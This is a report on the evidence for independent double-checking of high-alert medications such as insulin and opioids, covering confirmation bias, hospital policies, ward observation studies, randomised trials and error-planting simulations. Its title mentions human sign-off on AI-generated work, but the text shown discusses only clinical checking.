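# Independent double-checking of high-alert medications: the evidence, and what it suggests about human sign-off on AI-generated work

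## What an independent double check is and why hospitals require it

In an independent double check, two health professionals, usually nurses or pharmacists, separately verify a medicine before a patient receives it. Many hospitals require this for high-alert medications, which are especially likely to cause serious harm when given incorrectly. Common examples are insulin, heparin (which prevents blood clots), intravenous opioids and chemotherapy.

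Suppose a doctor has prescribed 3 units of insulin. The nurse preparing the dose misreads the prescription as 5 units, draws up 5, and goes to find a colleague. If the nurse holds up the syringe and says, "This is 5 units of insulin, can you check it?", the colleague will probably see that the plunger stands at 5 and agree, and the patient will get the wrong dose. If instead the nurse says only that a dose needs checking, the colleague has to read the prescription in the chart and then the syringe, and can see that the doctor prescribed 3 units but the syringe holds 5.

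*Independent Double Checks*, an article by the Institute for Safe Medication Practices (ISMP), an American medication-safety organisation, gives the nurse's question as an example of how not to ask. The question produces a primed check, in which the first checker (the person who prepares the drug and checks it first) has told the second checker (the colleague) what they should find. In a single check, one person alone verifies the drug, dose, patient, route and time, which nurses learn as the "five rights". In an independent double check, two people verify the same items separately, and neither tells the other what to expect.

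ISMP Canada's *Réduire le risque d’incidents ou d’accidents liés à la médication* (2005) allows the first checker to be present during the second check, provided that he or she does not suggest the result. In many pharmacy departments, staff often put prepared items in a separate area for someone else to check later, according to *Double checking the administration of medicines* (Alsulami, Conroy and Choonara, 2012). Definitions also differ on whether a double check must be independent. Alsulami and colleagues include independence, and so does a recent simulation trial, *Is independent double-checking superior to single-checking in medication administration error detection?* (2026), in which each nurse separately checks the five rights. Zhao, Liu and colleagues, in *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking* (2026), define a double check simply as two nurses verifying key details, and they point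 out that a record of a completed check does not show whether it was independent.

Independence matters because of confirmation bias, the tendency to see what one expects to see. A colleague who has just heard "5 units" expects to see a 5. Social loafing, the tendency to put less effort into a task when responsibility for it is shared, is a separate problem. Withholding the dose from the second nurse does not prevent it, because that nurse still knows that someone else has checked.

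### The arithmetic behind the rule

An administration error occurs when someone gives a dose in a way that departs from the prescription, the manufacturer's instructions or hospital policy. *Double-checking in the safe administration of medicines* (Halligan, Shamsan and Wilson, 2026) cites estimates of about 237 million medication errors a year in England, more than half of them during administration. Most do no harm, but some 66 million are potentially clinically significant. The estimated error rate is 5.6% for oral medicines and 35% for intravenous ones. Administration is the last step, so nobody later in the process can intercept a mistake.

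The case for a second person rests on multiplication. Suppose that each of two people misses 1 error in 10. If their misses are unrelated, the second person will also miss 1 in 10 of the errors that got past the first, and the two together will miss 1 in 100. Written out in general:

P(both miss) = P(first misses) × P(second misses, given that the first has missed)

The last term is the conditional miss rate. The answer of 1 in 100 is correct only if this rate equals the second checker's ordinary miss rate.

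ISMP made a version of this argument in March 2003, and *Double-Checking* (David U, 2003) reprinted it for Canadian hospital pharmacists. If a pharmacy makes an error in 5% of prescriptions and a second person misses 5% of errors, then 1 prescription in 400 (5% of 5%) goes out wrong. The 5% miss rate comes from a claim about pharmacy checks that needs examining separately. The first 5% is the rate of errors in the task, not the rate at which a check fails, but the calculation has the same weakness. It is correct only if the second person misses 5% of the particular errors that the first person makes and fails to notice.

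If two people each miss 1 error in 10, together they would miss 1 in 100, assuming that their misses are unrelated and that each person checks as well in a pair as alone. If the second checker instead overlooks half of the errors the first missed, the pair misses 5 in 100. If both relax a little and each misses 2 errors in 10, the pair misses 4 in 100 even when their misses are unrelated.

If two checkers tend to miss the same errors, the second check may add nothing, but the pair still catches whatever the first checker would have caught alone. If each checker is less careful because there is another, the pair can do worse than one careful person. When their misses are unrelated, this happens only if each misses more than about 32 errors in 100, up from the original 10. When their misses are related, a much smaller lapse is enough. For example, if each misses 20 errors in 100, and the second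 misses 60% of the errors the first missed, the pair misses 12 in 100, compared with 10 for one attentive person working alone. These numbers are only illustrative, but they show why it matters to measure both effects, and why a policy cannot secure the benefit just by adding a person.

### Errors that two people share

Whether two checkers are likely to miss the same error depends largely on what caused it. ISMP separates endogenous errors, which arise within one person, from exogenous errors, which arise from the surroundings. A slip in arithmetic is endogenous, and a second calculation is likely to expose it because another person doing the same sum will rarely make the same slip. Exogenous causes, such as a confusing label, a look-alike package or a screen that shows decimal points badly, can mislead anyone who reads them and are usually still there when the second checker arrives. David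 U, drawing on the Toronto professor John Senders, says that two people who check separately may still have a high probability of making the same error.

In the insulin example, whether the second check catches the error depends on why the nurse read a 3 as a 5. If the nurse was tired and the 3 was clear, the colleague will almost certainly read it correctly. If the doctor wrote a 3 that looks like a 5, the colleague may also read 5, find that the syringe matches, and sign, even though neither nurse influenced the other and both followed the policy. "Independent" therefore has two meanings. A hospital can require procedural independence, in which the checkers do not influence each other. Multiplying their error rates requires statistical independence, in which one checker's miss does not make the other's any more or less likely, and keeping the checkers from talking cannot guarantee that.

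An error can have both individual and shared causes. ISMP Canada describes a patient recovering from surgery who was to receive 0.2 mg of hydromorphone, a strong opioid, from a patient-controlled pump. The nurse programmed the pump for 2 mg. A second nurse, checking the settings independently, caught the error and prevented a tenfold overdose. One person made the mistake, but ISMP Canada also blames complicated programming and poor pump design for how often such slips happen. Shared working conditions matter most when both people do the same task, and the second nurse probably avoided the mistake because reading a setting off a display is a different task from keying it in.

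For exogenous errors, the better remedy is often to remove the cause. Anthony Grasha, a psychologist who studied pharmacy errors and whom David U consulted, thought that fixing bad screens, ill-defined characters and poor contrast was the most important step in making double checks work. ISMP regards the manual double check as a weak safeguard on its own and wants hospitals to reserve it for selected high-risk drugs and tasks. It prefers barcode scanning for confirming the drug, dose and patient, and considers a second person more useful for catching a wrongly programmed pump or mixed-up infusion lines.

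### Comparing, calculating and judging

So far, this report has used "checking" for several different mental tasks. *What are we doing when we double check?* (Pfeiffer, Zimmermann and Schwappach, 2020) separates them, which changes what one can reasonably ask of a second person.

In their framework, a check is a comparison of information from two sources, such as a prescription and the label on an infusion bag. A double check is the same comparison made twice, whether or not by different people. One nurse who compares the label and prescription on two occasions has made a double check, and a barcode scanner can make one of the comparisons. Calculating a dose or an infusion rate, or counting tablets, is a separate task because it produces a new value. The framework also distinguishes the plausibility review, in which a professional uses their own knowledge to judge whether an order makes sense.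 For example, a nurse may realise that a drug needs a different dilution fluid from the one prescribed. Comparing the bag with the prescription would not reveal this error, because the two agree.

Two people can do a calculation fully independently. The second person works from the original data and writes down a result before seeing the first person's, so the first result cannot influence the second. The second person then compares the two figures, and in the framework this comparison is itself a check, but only a single check.

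To compare a prescription with a syringe, a checker has to read one of them first, and that creates an expectation about the other. Pfeiffer and colleagues regard this as an unavoidable form of priming and conclude that procedures can only limit confirmation bias in comparisons. Their point is sound, although priming by a document is less dangerous than priming by a colleague. A checker who reads the prescription first takes the expectation from the standard the syringe should match, whereas one who hears "5 units" from a colleague takes it from the possible error and may never open the chart. Even if two people make the comparison without influencing each other, each expects the second source to match the first, so both are liable to overlook the same small discrepancy.

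A case that David U reprints shows the difference within a single check. A pharmacist correctly calculated an infant's dose of interferon as 0.068 mL but typed 0.68 mL into the computer, ten times too much. A second pharmacist repeated the calculation and also got 0.068, but then misread the 0.68 in the computer entry as 0.068, and the error reached the patient. His independent calculation was correct, but the check failed when he compared it with the entry, because he had the correct number in mind and saw it on the screen.

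Some checking methods can weaken the expectation. Pfeiffer and colleagues suggest reading the digits of an infusion rate from right to left, which makes it harder to see the number as a familiar whole. ISMP Canada advises having the second checker read the pump's values before hearing or seeing the order. Both methods are meant to make the checker register the actual values before deciding whether they are right.

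Judging whether an order is plausible calls for almost the opposite frame of mind from comparing items, because the checker must use the prior knowledge that gets in the way of a comparison. Pfeiffer and colleagues argue that independence is unimportant for this kind of review and that quiet, time and freedom from interruption matter more. ISMP implicitly disagrees. Its questions for a double check include whether the dose suits the patient's weight, age and laboratory results, and it wants both practitioners to answer independently. ISMP seems to have the better case here. It lists deference to authority among the reasons checks fail, and a junior nurse who has just heard a senior colleague approve a dose is badly placed to question it. Pfeiffer and colleagues are more persuasive on timing. They cite an experiment with a chemotherapy checklist in which a question meant to prompt critical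 thinking did not help nurses find errors of clinical judgement, and they infer that people have trouble switching from mechanical comparison to reflection on the spot.

Pfeiffer and colleagues would also drop the term "primed check" and instead describe how each procedure limits confirmation bias. That would be more exact, since every comparison involves some priming. But the term is still useful, because an observer on a ward can hear whether one nurse tells another the answer, and such observers rarely find an independent check.

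### Where the practice came from

How the second check became routine is poorly documented. Halligan and colleagues, who surveyed English hospitals, report that historical evidence for the United Kingdom is not easily available. They understand that many hospital trusts, the bodies that run hospitals in the National Health Service, adopted it over the past 25 to 30 years, after investigations of errors recommended it. They suggest that local rules may have grown case by case, so that after a mistake with an intravenous fluid, for example, a hospital would add intravenous fluids to its list for double-checking. Alsulami and colleagues say that nursing adopted the practice on the assumption that it would reduce errors. That assumption was natural, given the arithmetic, and it seems to have been made well before anyone seriously tested it.

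Legal requirements don't explain much either. According to Halligan and colleagues, British nursing bodies have said that regulations require a double check only for medicines that need complex calculations. In Canada, the College of Nurses of Ontario's *CNO examines independent double-checks* states that no law or standard requires nurses to have colleagues independently check their work. England's Patient Safety Alert 20 did recommend double-checking systems, such as an independent check or a "smart" infusion pump, but *Procedural and documentation variations in intravenous infusion administration* notes that the alert did not explain how staff should carry them out.

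Hospitals also want two people for reasons that have little to do with catching mistakes. Halligan and colleagues mention the diversion of controlled drugs. Opioids and benzodiazepines can be misused, and a second person makes them harder to steal. ISMP finds that many practitioners see the main purpose of a double check as sharing responsibility. *Understanding the informal aspects of medication processes to maintain patient safety*, an ethnography of English children's wards, found that primed checks had developed as a practical way to obtain the two signatures the hospital required. One nurse there recalled asking the children's service to drop the rule for oral medicines and being refused immediately. A primed check serves these purposes well enough, because a colleague who already knows the dose can still witness that the morphine went to the patient and sign for it.

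## What hospital policies ask for and what observers see on the wards

Most English hospitals tell their staff that a double check must be independent, but few explain how to ensure that it is. Halligan and colleagues sent freedom of information requests to 118 acute hospital trusts in September 2023. They received policies from 94 trusts and could use those from 82. All 82 required a double check for at least some controlled drugs (legally restricted medicines such as opioids), but their rules for other medicines varied.

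| Medicines for which the trust required a double check | Share of the 82 trusts |
|---|---|
| Controlled drugs (some or all) | 100% |
| Doses that need a complex calculation | 78% |
| Medicines for children | 78% |
| Intravenous medicines | 77% |
| Chemotherapy or other cytotoxic drugs | 59% |
| Injectable medicines in general | 46% |
| Intravenous fluids | 38% |

Even where the figure for a drug is low, a nurse may still need a second person to check it. In 47 trusts the policy did not mention insulin by name, but a general rule about injections covered it. Other trusts required a second practitioner for every insulin dose, or only for insulin drawn from a vial, and some let the patient act as second checker. Whether the nurse who drew up 5 units instead of 3 needed a colleague could therefore have depended on the hospital. Trusts rarely defined a "complex" calculation, and they disagreed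 about the age at which a patient stops being a child. Some may also have sent only part of their paperwork, so the real rules could be stricter than those in the table.

Fifty-two trusts (63%) stated that the two checks must be independent. Only 21 (26%) explained how to do this or why it matters, for example by telling the second person to finish their own calculation before confirming a colleague's answer. Most policies listed some or all of the five rights and required two practitioners to check each one. A nurse who looked up the rule would usually learn what to check, but not that telling a colleague the dose first means the second check is no longer independent.

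Halligan and colleagues also surveyed medication safety officers, who are responsible for learning from medication errors in each trust. Of the 48 who replied, 2 thought checking on the wards always followed the policy, 14 said most of the time, 16 some of the time and 3 rarely. The rest were unsure or skipped the question. These are second-hand impressions, since the officers do not check drugs at the bedside, and only 39% of those invited took part. Their comments are more informative. One wrote that staff do carry out the second check, but that the first nurse tends to ask "can you check this morphine?" rather than "what is this?" Another had worked across the organisation to get nurses to check against the prescription instead of against what the first nurse tells them.

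### What observers saw in a Sydney children's hospital

Someone has to listen on the ward to find out whether checks are independent. Researchers did this on a large scale in a 340-bed children's hospital in Sydney between April and September 2016. The hospital's policy was much clearer than most of the English ones. It required an independent double check for nearly all medicines, prohibited nurses from sharing details of the medicine before or during the check, and included a flow chart of each nurse's steps. A double check was optional for the remaining medicines, which were mostly lower-risk products such as skin creams, vitamins and oral antibiotics.

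Seven observers with nursing or pharmacy qualifications followed 298 nurses on nine wards and watched them give 5,140 doses to 1,523 children. They observed between 7 a.m. and 10 p.m., including at weekends. The observers had trained for eight weeks, partly on the wards, which gave the nurses time to get used to them. The researchers repeatedly tested each observer against a reference observer. Agreement on the type of double check exceeded 0.76 on the kappa scale, where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement.

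The observers recorded what the nurse prepared and gave, without looking at the patients' charts. A reviewer later compared this record with the chart to find administration errors. The reviewer did not know which doses had been double-checked, and so could not, even unconsciously, look harder for mistakes in the unchecked ones.

An observer counted a double check as independent only if the nurses worked separately at every step the observer could see: comparing the medicine with the chart, checking the amount in the syringe, and checking the finished product. A hint at any step made it a primed check. If the nurses left out a step, the check was incomplete. The researchers did not count the check of the patient's identity.

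Zhao and colleagues include this study in their review of adherence and highlight how rarely nurses checked independently. Of the 3,563 doses for which the hospital required a double check, 1.0% received an independent check and 92.5% received a primed one.

| | Double check required | Double check optional |
|---|---|---|
| Doses observed | 3,563 | 1,577 |
| Independent double check | 36 (1.0%) | 7 (0.4%) |
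| Primed check | 3,296 (92.5%) | 409 (25.9%) |
| Incomplete check or none | 231 (6.5%) | 1,161 (73.6%) |
| Errors per 100 doses, with a double check | 72 | 29 |
| Errors per 100 doses, without a complete one | 71 | 37 |
| Adjusted odds ratio for an error (95% interval) | 0.89 (0.65 to 1.21) | 0.71 (0.54 to 0.95) |

A second nurse completed some kind of check for 93.5% of the doses that needed one, so adherence was high by the usual measure. The 1% figure partly reflects a strict definition. A nurse who said "can you check this paracetamol?" and then stayed silent counted as priming the check, as did one who read out the drug, the dose and the volume in the syringe. The researchers could not tell whether the amount of priming made a difference. Still, the nurses knew they were being watched, which would tend to make them follow the policy more closely than usual, so independent checks were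 probably no more common when no one was observing.

The error rates are based on the same broad definition of an administration error as in the first section of this report, excluding only timing errors. One dose could contain several errors, so 72 errors per 100 doses does not mean that 72 of every 100 doses contained an error.

The odds ratio compares doses that had a double check with doses that did not, after adjusting for 13 characteristics of the patients, the nurses and the circumstances. The odds of an error are the number of doses with an error divided by the number without. A ratio of 1 means the check made no difference, and a ratio below 1 means errors were less common with it. For required checks, the estimate was 0.89, with a range from 0.65 to 1.21. If 60 in every 100 unchecked doses contained an error, a ratio of 0.65 would mean that about 49 in every 100 checked doses did,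 and a ratio of 1.21 would mean about 64. The data are therefore consistent with a worthwhile benefit, no benefit or slight harm. The estimate for the potential severity of errors was similar, at 0.86 (0.65 to 1.15).

When nurses chose to do an optional double check, errors were less common (ratio 0.71) and potentially less severe (ratio 0.75, range 0.57 to 0.99). Most of the difference came from wrong doses, which occurred 17 times per 100 with a double check and 29 times per 100 without.

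### What the comparison cannot show

The Sydney study provides almost no evidence about the independent checks that the hospital had asked for, though it is often cited as evidence that double-checking does not work. Among the required checks, the researchers saw only 36 that were independent. If about 70% of such doses normally contain an error, a sample of 36 gives an estimate of the rate only to within about 15 percentage points either way, so a useful improvement could easily go undetected. The researchers therefore combined independent with primed checks. Since 99 in 100 of the combined group were primed, the result effectively compares primed checks with single checks.

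The group without a double check contained only 231 doses, which is the main reason the range around 0.89 is so wide. The researchers also put incomplete checks in this group, so a second nurse had done part of the work for some of its doses. That would make the two groups look more alike than if no second nurse had helped.

The nurses also did not leave doses unchecked at random. In interviews with 77 Dutch hospital staff, summarised by Zhao and colleagues, nurses said they weighed the risk before deciding whether to look for a colleague. They were more likely to skip the check for a drug they gave often than for a difficult calculation or a complicated patient. If nurses in Sydney did the same, the unchecked doses were the easier ones, and similar error rates for checked and unchecked doses could hide a real benefit. But nurses also skip checks when they are rushed, and rushed nurses probably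 make more mistakes, which would make checking look better than it is. The 13 adjustments deal with some of this, but they cannot capture a nurse's own judgement that a dose looks tricky.

Nurses' choices affect the optional checks even more directly. Nurses who asked for one were more likely to have under two years' experience and to be using a paper chart, and less likely to be doing two things at once. They asked more often after 6 p.m. and for medicines not taken by mouth. The researchers suggest that nurses, especially inexperienced ones, asked for help when they were unsure, and that a check may do more good then. This is plausible, but careful nurses may also ask for more checks and make fewer errors, even if the colleague contributes nothing.

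The figures do not show that optional double checks work and required ones do not. The ranges overlap considerably, at 0.65 to 1.21 for required checks and 0.54 to 0.95 for optional ones. By a rough calculation from these ranges, a gap at least this large would arise by chance about 29% of the time if the true effects were the same. Of the 416 optional double checks, 409 were primed. If they did prevent errors, then primed checks can work, and priming alone cannot explain the disappointing result for required checks.

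Finally, the study measured errors in the doses nurses gave. If a second checker spotted a mistake and the first checker corrected it, the dose counted as correct. The results therefore include neither the second checker's detection rate nor a conditional miss rate, which are both needed to calculate the effect of double-checking. Researchers can measure these rates more easily by planting errors, and in a simulation they can also ensure that the checks are independent.

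### Other ward studies

A few years before the Sydney study, the pharmacist Zayed Alsulami watched nurses give 2,000 doses to 876 patients at the Derbyshire Children's Hospital in England, where policy required two nurses to check every medicine. He recorded whether both nurses took part in each of 15 steps, four of which applied only to intravenous drugs, rather than classifying each double check as a whole. Alsulami, Choonara and Conroy (2014) reported the results in *Paediatric nurses' adherence to the double-checking process during medication administration*, and Alsulami's doctoral thesis, *Medication errors in children* (2013), breaks them down by step.

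For 11 of the steps, adherence was 90% or higher. Both nurses checked that they had the correct drug for 98% of doses, the measured amount for 99% and the patient's identity for 96%. Four steps fell short:

| Step | Doses for which nurses followed the double-checking policy |
|---|---|
| Both nurses present when the patient receives the medicine | 83% |
| Rate of an intravenous injection | 71% |
| Labelling of syringes used to flush the line | 67% |
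| Independent calculation of the dose | 30% |

The last figure refers only to the calculation, though summaries sometimes give it as the share of all doses that nurses checked independently. Of the steps covered above, the calculation was the only one for which the policy explicitly asked the nurses to work separately and then compare answers. For most of the others, two nurses looking at the same label together would have counted as following the policy. The Derby and Sydney results are therefore more alike than they look from the headline numbers, because in both hospitals a second nurse nearly always took part and independent work was much less common. The 30% may be a little too low, since an observer cannot see someone doing a sum in their head.

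Alsulami found 191 administration errors, or 9.6 per 100 doses. In 64 cases nurses left the medicine with a parent and did not watch the child take it, which broke the hospital's rules but did not necessarily harm anyone. Another 51 involved poor technique, such as injecting an antibiotic over two minutes instead of five. Another 44 were preparation errors, including unlabelled syringes, and 32 were doses given more than an hour early or late. A second nurse who looks at a syringe in the medication room and then leaves cannot catch an injection given too fast or a tablet a parent forgets to give. Some of the errors that survive double-checking are probably of this kind, and a more independent check would not prevent them.

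He found no wrong doses, even though nurses seldom calculated the dose independently. This is only partly reassuring, because simple painkillers such as paracetamol made up 62% of what he watched, and he had to track up to 15 steps while looking for errors. In Sydney, where a separate reviewer compared every recorded dose with the chart, wrong doses were common. Because the Derby policy covered every medicine, there were also no single-checked doses to compare error rates with.

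Adherence figures can become unreliable as authors repeat them, as happened with an earlier study at the same hospital, in which Conroy and colleagues (2007) observed 752 doses. A systematic review led by Koyama (2020) reports that the nurses followed the double-checking policy for 84% of patients. *Double-checking medication administration*, a briefing for policymakers by Ramasamy, Baysari and colleagues (2013), reports a double check on only 41 of 141 occasions, or 16% of patients. One account has probably confused the patients who missed a check with those who had one, since the two percentages add up to 100 and 41 is 16% of the 253 patients in the study. Alsulami's thesis reports that nurses in the earlier study checked identity for 89% of doses and that Conroy and colleagues thought failure to follow the double-checking procedure was a risk, but it does not show which figure is correct,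 so neither is safe to use.

The most favourable ward result comes from Finland, where Härkänen and colleagues (2015) observed 32 nurses giving 1,058 doses to 122 adults on four medical and surgical wards. Koyama reports that nurses double-checked 81% of the doses, and that the odds of an error were less than half as high when they did (odds ratio 0.44, range 0.27 to 0.72). This is a much larger effect than either of the Sydney estimates. What produced it is hard to know, partly because it is unclear how the nurses did the checks. Koyama lists them as independent, but the Sydney researchers write that the study did not define double-checking. The Finnish team also used a stepwise analysis, in which researchers test many possible factors and keep those that best predict errors. This tends to exaggerate the effects of the factors they keep. As in Sydney, nobody assigned the checks at random,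 so the double-checked doses may have differed from the others in ways that the analysis missed.

Observers in 12 rural American hospitals recorded how many errors in preparing and giving medicines reached the patient under different systems. Nine of 10 errors reached the patient with a double check, 16 of 23 with a single check and 4 of 12 with barcode scanning. These are some of the few ward figures that resemble a detection rate, but they rest on only 45 errors. The double check appears to have done worst, though it would have roughly matched the single check if it had caught two more errors. Koyama rated the study as poor.

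Incident reports are even harder to interpret. Staff at a Glasgow children's hospital reported 195 medication errors over 65 months. According to the 2012 review by Alsulami and colleagues, 130 happened despite a double check and 58 without one, with 7 uncertain. These counts mean little without the share of all doses that staff double-checked. If they double-checked 90% of doses, an unchecked dose was about four times as likely as a checked one to have a reported error. If they double-checked only half, it was less than half as likely. Staff also report only some errors, and may be more willing to report one when somebody has clearly broken a rule.

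### What the second nurse's time costs

The Sydney observers timed 803 of the double checks. Measured from the second nurse's arrival, a check took 6.4 minutes on average, with intravenous medicines taking 7.9 minutes and others 5.5. The hospital gave about 1,800 doses a day and required a double check for roughly 69% of them. This adds up to about 133 hours of nursing time a day, or nearly 17 eight-hour shifts, and costs about 2.7 million Australian dollars a year, which Halligan and colleagues convert to £1.3 million. These estimates cover only the second nurse's time and leave out the time the first nurse spends finding a colleague.

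Other wards may spend far less time on double-checking. Ramasamy and colleagues describe an older Australian study on a geriatric unit, where researchers estimated that using one nurse instead of two would save 17 hours per 1,000 doses, compared with 107 hours per 1,000 double checks in Sydney. The geriatric unit's figure covered medicines swallowed, inhaled or applied to the skin, and children's doses, like those in Sydney, usually take more preparation. A hospital therefore cannot simply apply the Sydney figure to its own wards. Halligan and colleagues mention an American intensive care unit where double-checking took up the equivalent of one full-time nurse.

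The cost matters less if the check prevents serious harm, but none of these studies was large enough to measure that. Koyama found no study that measured whether double-checking reduces harm to patients. Only about 1% to 4% of administration errors injure anyone, so even a check that prevented many errors might prevent few injuries. Preventing a rare catastrophe, such as a tenfold opioid overdose, could still justify a good deal of nursing time, but a few thousand observed doses are unlikely to include one.

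### Why nurses depart from the policy

Many nurses do not understand a double check as the policy intends. In a survey of children's nurses that Ramasamy and colleagues cite, 40% said each nurse performs the task independently and the two then compare answers. Another 34% thought one nurse performs the task and the other checks the work. After his observations at Derby, Alsulami sent a questionnaire to 124 nurses, and 48 completed it. Forty said they knew exactly what the hospital's process involved, but only one of the 35 who wrote it down gave a complete description. Eighteen had never seen the written policy, and 26 had received no training in it. The test was hard, because a complete answer had to list most of the steps, and a nurse might do all of them without thinking to write them down. Even so, typical answers such as "medication checked by 2 trained staff" left out working separately.

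Better-worded policies would help, but probably not enough. Koyama thinks nurses may be unsure how to carry out even a well-defined check, citing a survey of oncology nurses by Schwappach and colleagues (2016) among other work. The Sydney policy was explicit and came with a flow chart, but independent checks were very rare. The researchers suspect that independent checking on this scale may be impractical on a busy ward, and they doubt that more training would change much. Another possible explanation is that few of the nurses had read the policy closely.

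Zhao and colleagues reviewed 14 studies published up to November 2024 for obstacles to double-checking. The most common were interruptions, heavy workloads, crowded medication rooms and the lack of a free colleague. At Derby, 41 of the 48 nurses blamed interruptions and 31 blamed the lack of a second nurse. Newly qualified nurses in Melbourne double-checked 97% of the relevant medicines while preparing them but only 80% at the bedside, because colleagues who were already in the medication room had to make a separate trip to the patient. Junior nurses in New Zealand hesitated to ask senior colleagues to check their medicines because they feared annoying them or seeming to doubt their competence.

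These obstacles explain skipped checks better than primed ones. In Sydney the second nurse had nearly always arrived and spent more than six minutes on the task. Keeping quiet about the dose would not have required another person. It might have taken longer, since a child may be on several medicines and the second nurse would have had to find the right chart entry unaided. Under the Sydney definition, telling a colleague which drug to look for primes the check, but it is also the natural way to ask for help. Hospitals could avoid this by having the first nurse point to the chart and say only that the next dose needs checking, as in the insulin example.

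Comparing weekends with weekdays is a small test of whether pressure is to blame. In Sydney, the odds that nurses did a required double check were 50% higher at weekends. At Derby, nurses calculated the dose independently for 48% of weekend doses and 25% of weekday ones. Alsulami suggests this is because fewer doctors and other staff interrupt them at weekends. But both nurses went to the bedside for only 68% of weekend doses, compared with 87% on weekdays, and fewer interruptions can't easily explain that. Perhaps there were fewer nurses to spare. When he asked the nurses, 45 of the 48 said weekends made no difference.

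Computers have had mixed effects on double-checking. Sydney nurses were less likely to do a required double check with the electronic medication system than with a paper chart (an odds ratio of 0.72). The researchers think this may be because both nurses had to log in to sign. An English medication safety officer gave Halligan and colleagues the same reason why nurses there could not support a compulsory second check. In two Dutch hospitals, however, nurses found checking easier with barcode scanning, because the computer compared the patient's and the drug's details with the record and completed five of the seven checking steps.

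### Attempts to raise adherence

Hospitals can raise the number of recorded checks fairly quickly. Zhao and colleagues describe an American rehabilitation hospital where nurses had documented a second check for only 35% of insulin doses. The hospital introduced small stickers for the second nurse to sign and the first nurse to put on the patient's chart, and it put up posters to encourage the practice. About four weeks later, the figure was 72%. In an American children's radiology service, the share of infusion pumps whose settings two people had verified rose from 0 to 90% after staff tried a series of reminders and changes to the computer record. Staff caught four programming errors before the drug reached the patient. A large Chinese hospital reported 100% adherence to independent double-checking of high-alert medications, based on inspections and nursing records.

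Only the radiology figures include errors caught, and none of the three results measures how often the second person worked independently. The Chinese figure is the hardest to accept at face value. If inspectors in Sydney had counted only whether a second nurse took part, they would have recorded more than 90% adherence on wards where 1 in 100 required checks was independent.

Researchers secretly watched nurses in a Malaysian intensive care unit for newborns before and after the unit introduced lectures, posters, feedback and a written procedure for giving medicines. Several steps improved, but the share of doses for which a second nurse checked the calculation fell from 79% to 5%. The researchers attributed the fall mainly to a shortage of free colleagues and to nurses' reluctance to interrupt those who were busy with other babies.

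## Randomised trials and simulations with planted errors

Nurses on a ward have some say in which doses get a second check, so an observer cannot be sure that the check itself explains a difference in errors. Researchers can avoid this problem by randomly assigning nurses to check alone or in pairs. Koyama found two trials that did this with real patients. Other researchers have run simulations, planting errors among the drugs, charts and pumps and counting how many the nurses catch.

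### Two trials with real patients

Kruse and colleagues (1992) ran the larger trial on three wards of an Australian geriatric assessment and rehabilitation unit. On one ward, two nurses gave the medicines together for 23 weeks, then a single nurse gave them for the next 23. A second ward did the reverse, and the third used two nurses throughout. The nurses gave 129,234 doses, and the researchers counted 319 errors. There were 2.12 errors per 1,000 doses with two nurses (95% interval 1.69 to 2.55) and 2.98 with one (2.45 to 3.51).

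The error rate fell by 29% in relative terms, but that is one fewer error in about every 1,160 doses. In this trial's geriatric unit, mentioned earlier, a second nurse added about 17 hours of work per 1,000 doses, so preventing one error took about 20 hours. If 1% to 4% of errors injure someone, preventing one injury would take roughly 500 to 2,000 hours. Kruse and colleagues doubted that so small an effect mattered clinically, as Schwappach, Taxis and Pfeiffer (2018) note in *Oncology nurses’ beliefs and attitudes towards the double-check of chemotherapy medications*. But the trial covered only unrestricted medicines that patients swallow, inhale or apply to the skin. It left out injected insulin, heparin and intravenous opioids, where a single mistake can do far more harm.

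The error rates are also too low to be realistic. At Derby, Alsulami saw 9.6 errors per 100 doses, about 40 times the rate Kruse and colleagues recorded. Children's wards differ from geriatric ones, but the main reason is probably that Kruse and colleagues relied on charts and incident reports. Charts show doses that nobody signed for, but a wrong tablet that nobody noticed appears in neither source. This could bias the comparison between single and double-checking in either direction. Two nurses might report more of the mistakes they notice, which would hide some of the benefit of double-checking, or each might leave the report to the other.

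Errors became less common on all three wards as the trial went on, perhaps because the nurses knew that someone was counting them. The design partly protects against this because two wards switched methods in opposite directions, so a general decline would lower the error rates for both methods. The bigger statistical weakness is that the analysis treated each dose as independent. Errors come in clusters, for example when a nurse misreads a chart and repeats the mistake at every round. Allowing for this would widen the two ranges, which already overlap slightly.

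Adjusting for clustering changed the result of the other trial. Modic and colleagues (2016) randomly assigned five medical and surgical units of a large American hospital either to double-check insulin injections or to follow the usual policy, which did not require it. Nurses gave 5,238 injections to 266 patients with diabetes. Before adjustment, double-checking appeared to cut the odds of an error by more than a quarter (odds ratio 0.72, range 0.64 to 0.81). But one careless nurse who gives many injections can produce many errors that have nothing to do with the policy. When the researchers adjusted for which nurse gave each dose, the odds ratio rose to 0.85 and the range widened to 0.59 to 1.21. This estimate is very close to the Sydney one for required checks, and just as uncertain.

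Even the figure of 0.85 probably overstates the benefit of double-checking. On the double-check units, the researchers counted errors that nurses reported anonymously, while on the other units they searched the electronic records. People report only some of their mistakes, so the double-check units would have looked safer even if the second nurse had prevented no errors. The trial also had only five units, so one group had at most two, and a difference in staffing or patients could easily be mistaken for an effect of the policy.

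Koyama adds that neither team measured whether the nurses did the checks as instructed. Like the ward observations, both trials therefore compare policies of double-checking and single-checking, and they do not show what two careful, separate checks could achieve.

### Some errors are much easier to catch than others

In a simulation, the researchers know how many errors there are. White and colleagues (2010) based one on an outpatient chemotherapy unit in Toronto, where a second nurse checks the settings of portable infusion pumps. Their mock clinic had charts, background noise, a mannequin and two actors playing patients, who interrupted the nurses by talking to them. Another actor played the first nurse and programmed the pumps. Ten nurses from the unit acted as the second checker. Each checked seven pumps with the unit's existing checklist and seven with a new one.

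The new checklist had a separate item for comparing the patient's wristband with the drug label. It also listed the pump settings first, in the same sequence as on the pump's screen, so that the nurse would read the pump before looking at the prescription. The last change was a general reminder to stop and consider whether the prescription made sense.

| Planted error | Errors per checklist | Caught with the existing checklist | Caught with the new checklist |
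|---|---|---|---|
| Pump programmed wrongly | 60 | 90% | 80% |
| Wrong patient | 20 | 15% | 80% |
| Label does not match the prescription | 20 | 45% | 60% |
| Order clinically unsuitable for the patient | 30 | 0% | 0% |

The nurses caught 66 of 130 errors with the existing checklist and 76 of 130 with the new one, by Alsulami and colleagues' count. The improvement came from wrong-patient errors, of which they caught 16 out of 20 instead of 3. The existing checklist already had an instruction at the top of the page to check the wristband, but nurses did not routinely follow it. Making the wristband check an item to tick off worked much better. Even though the nurses had to walk to the bedside, a check took 1 minute 55 seconds on average, compared with 2 minutes 16 seconds before.

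This is the result people tend to quote. In a table of detection rates, ECRI's *Independent double checks worth the effort if used judiciously and properly* describes the study as a test of wrong-patient errors and reports a 433% increase in detection. The arithmetic is right, but the entry omits that the same nurses missed every clinically unsuitable order.

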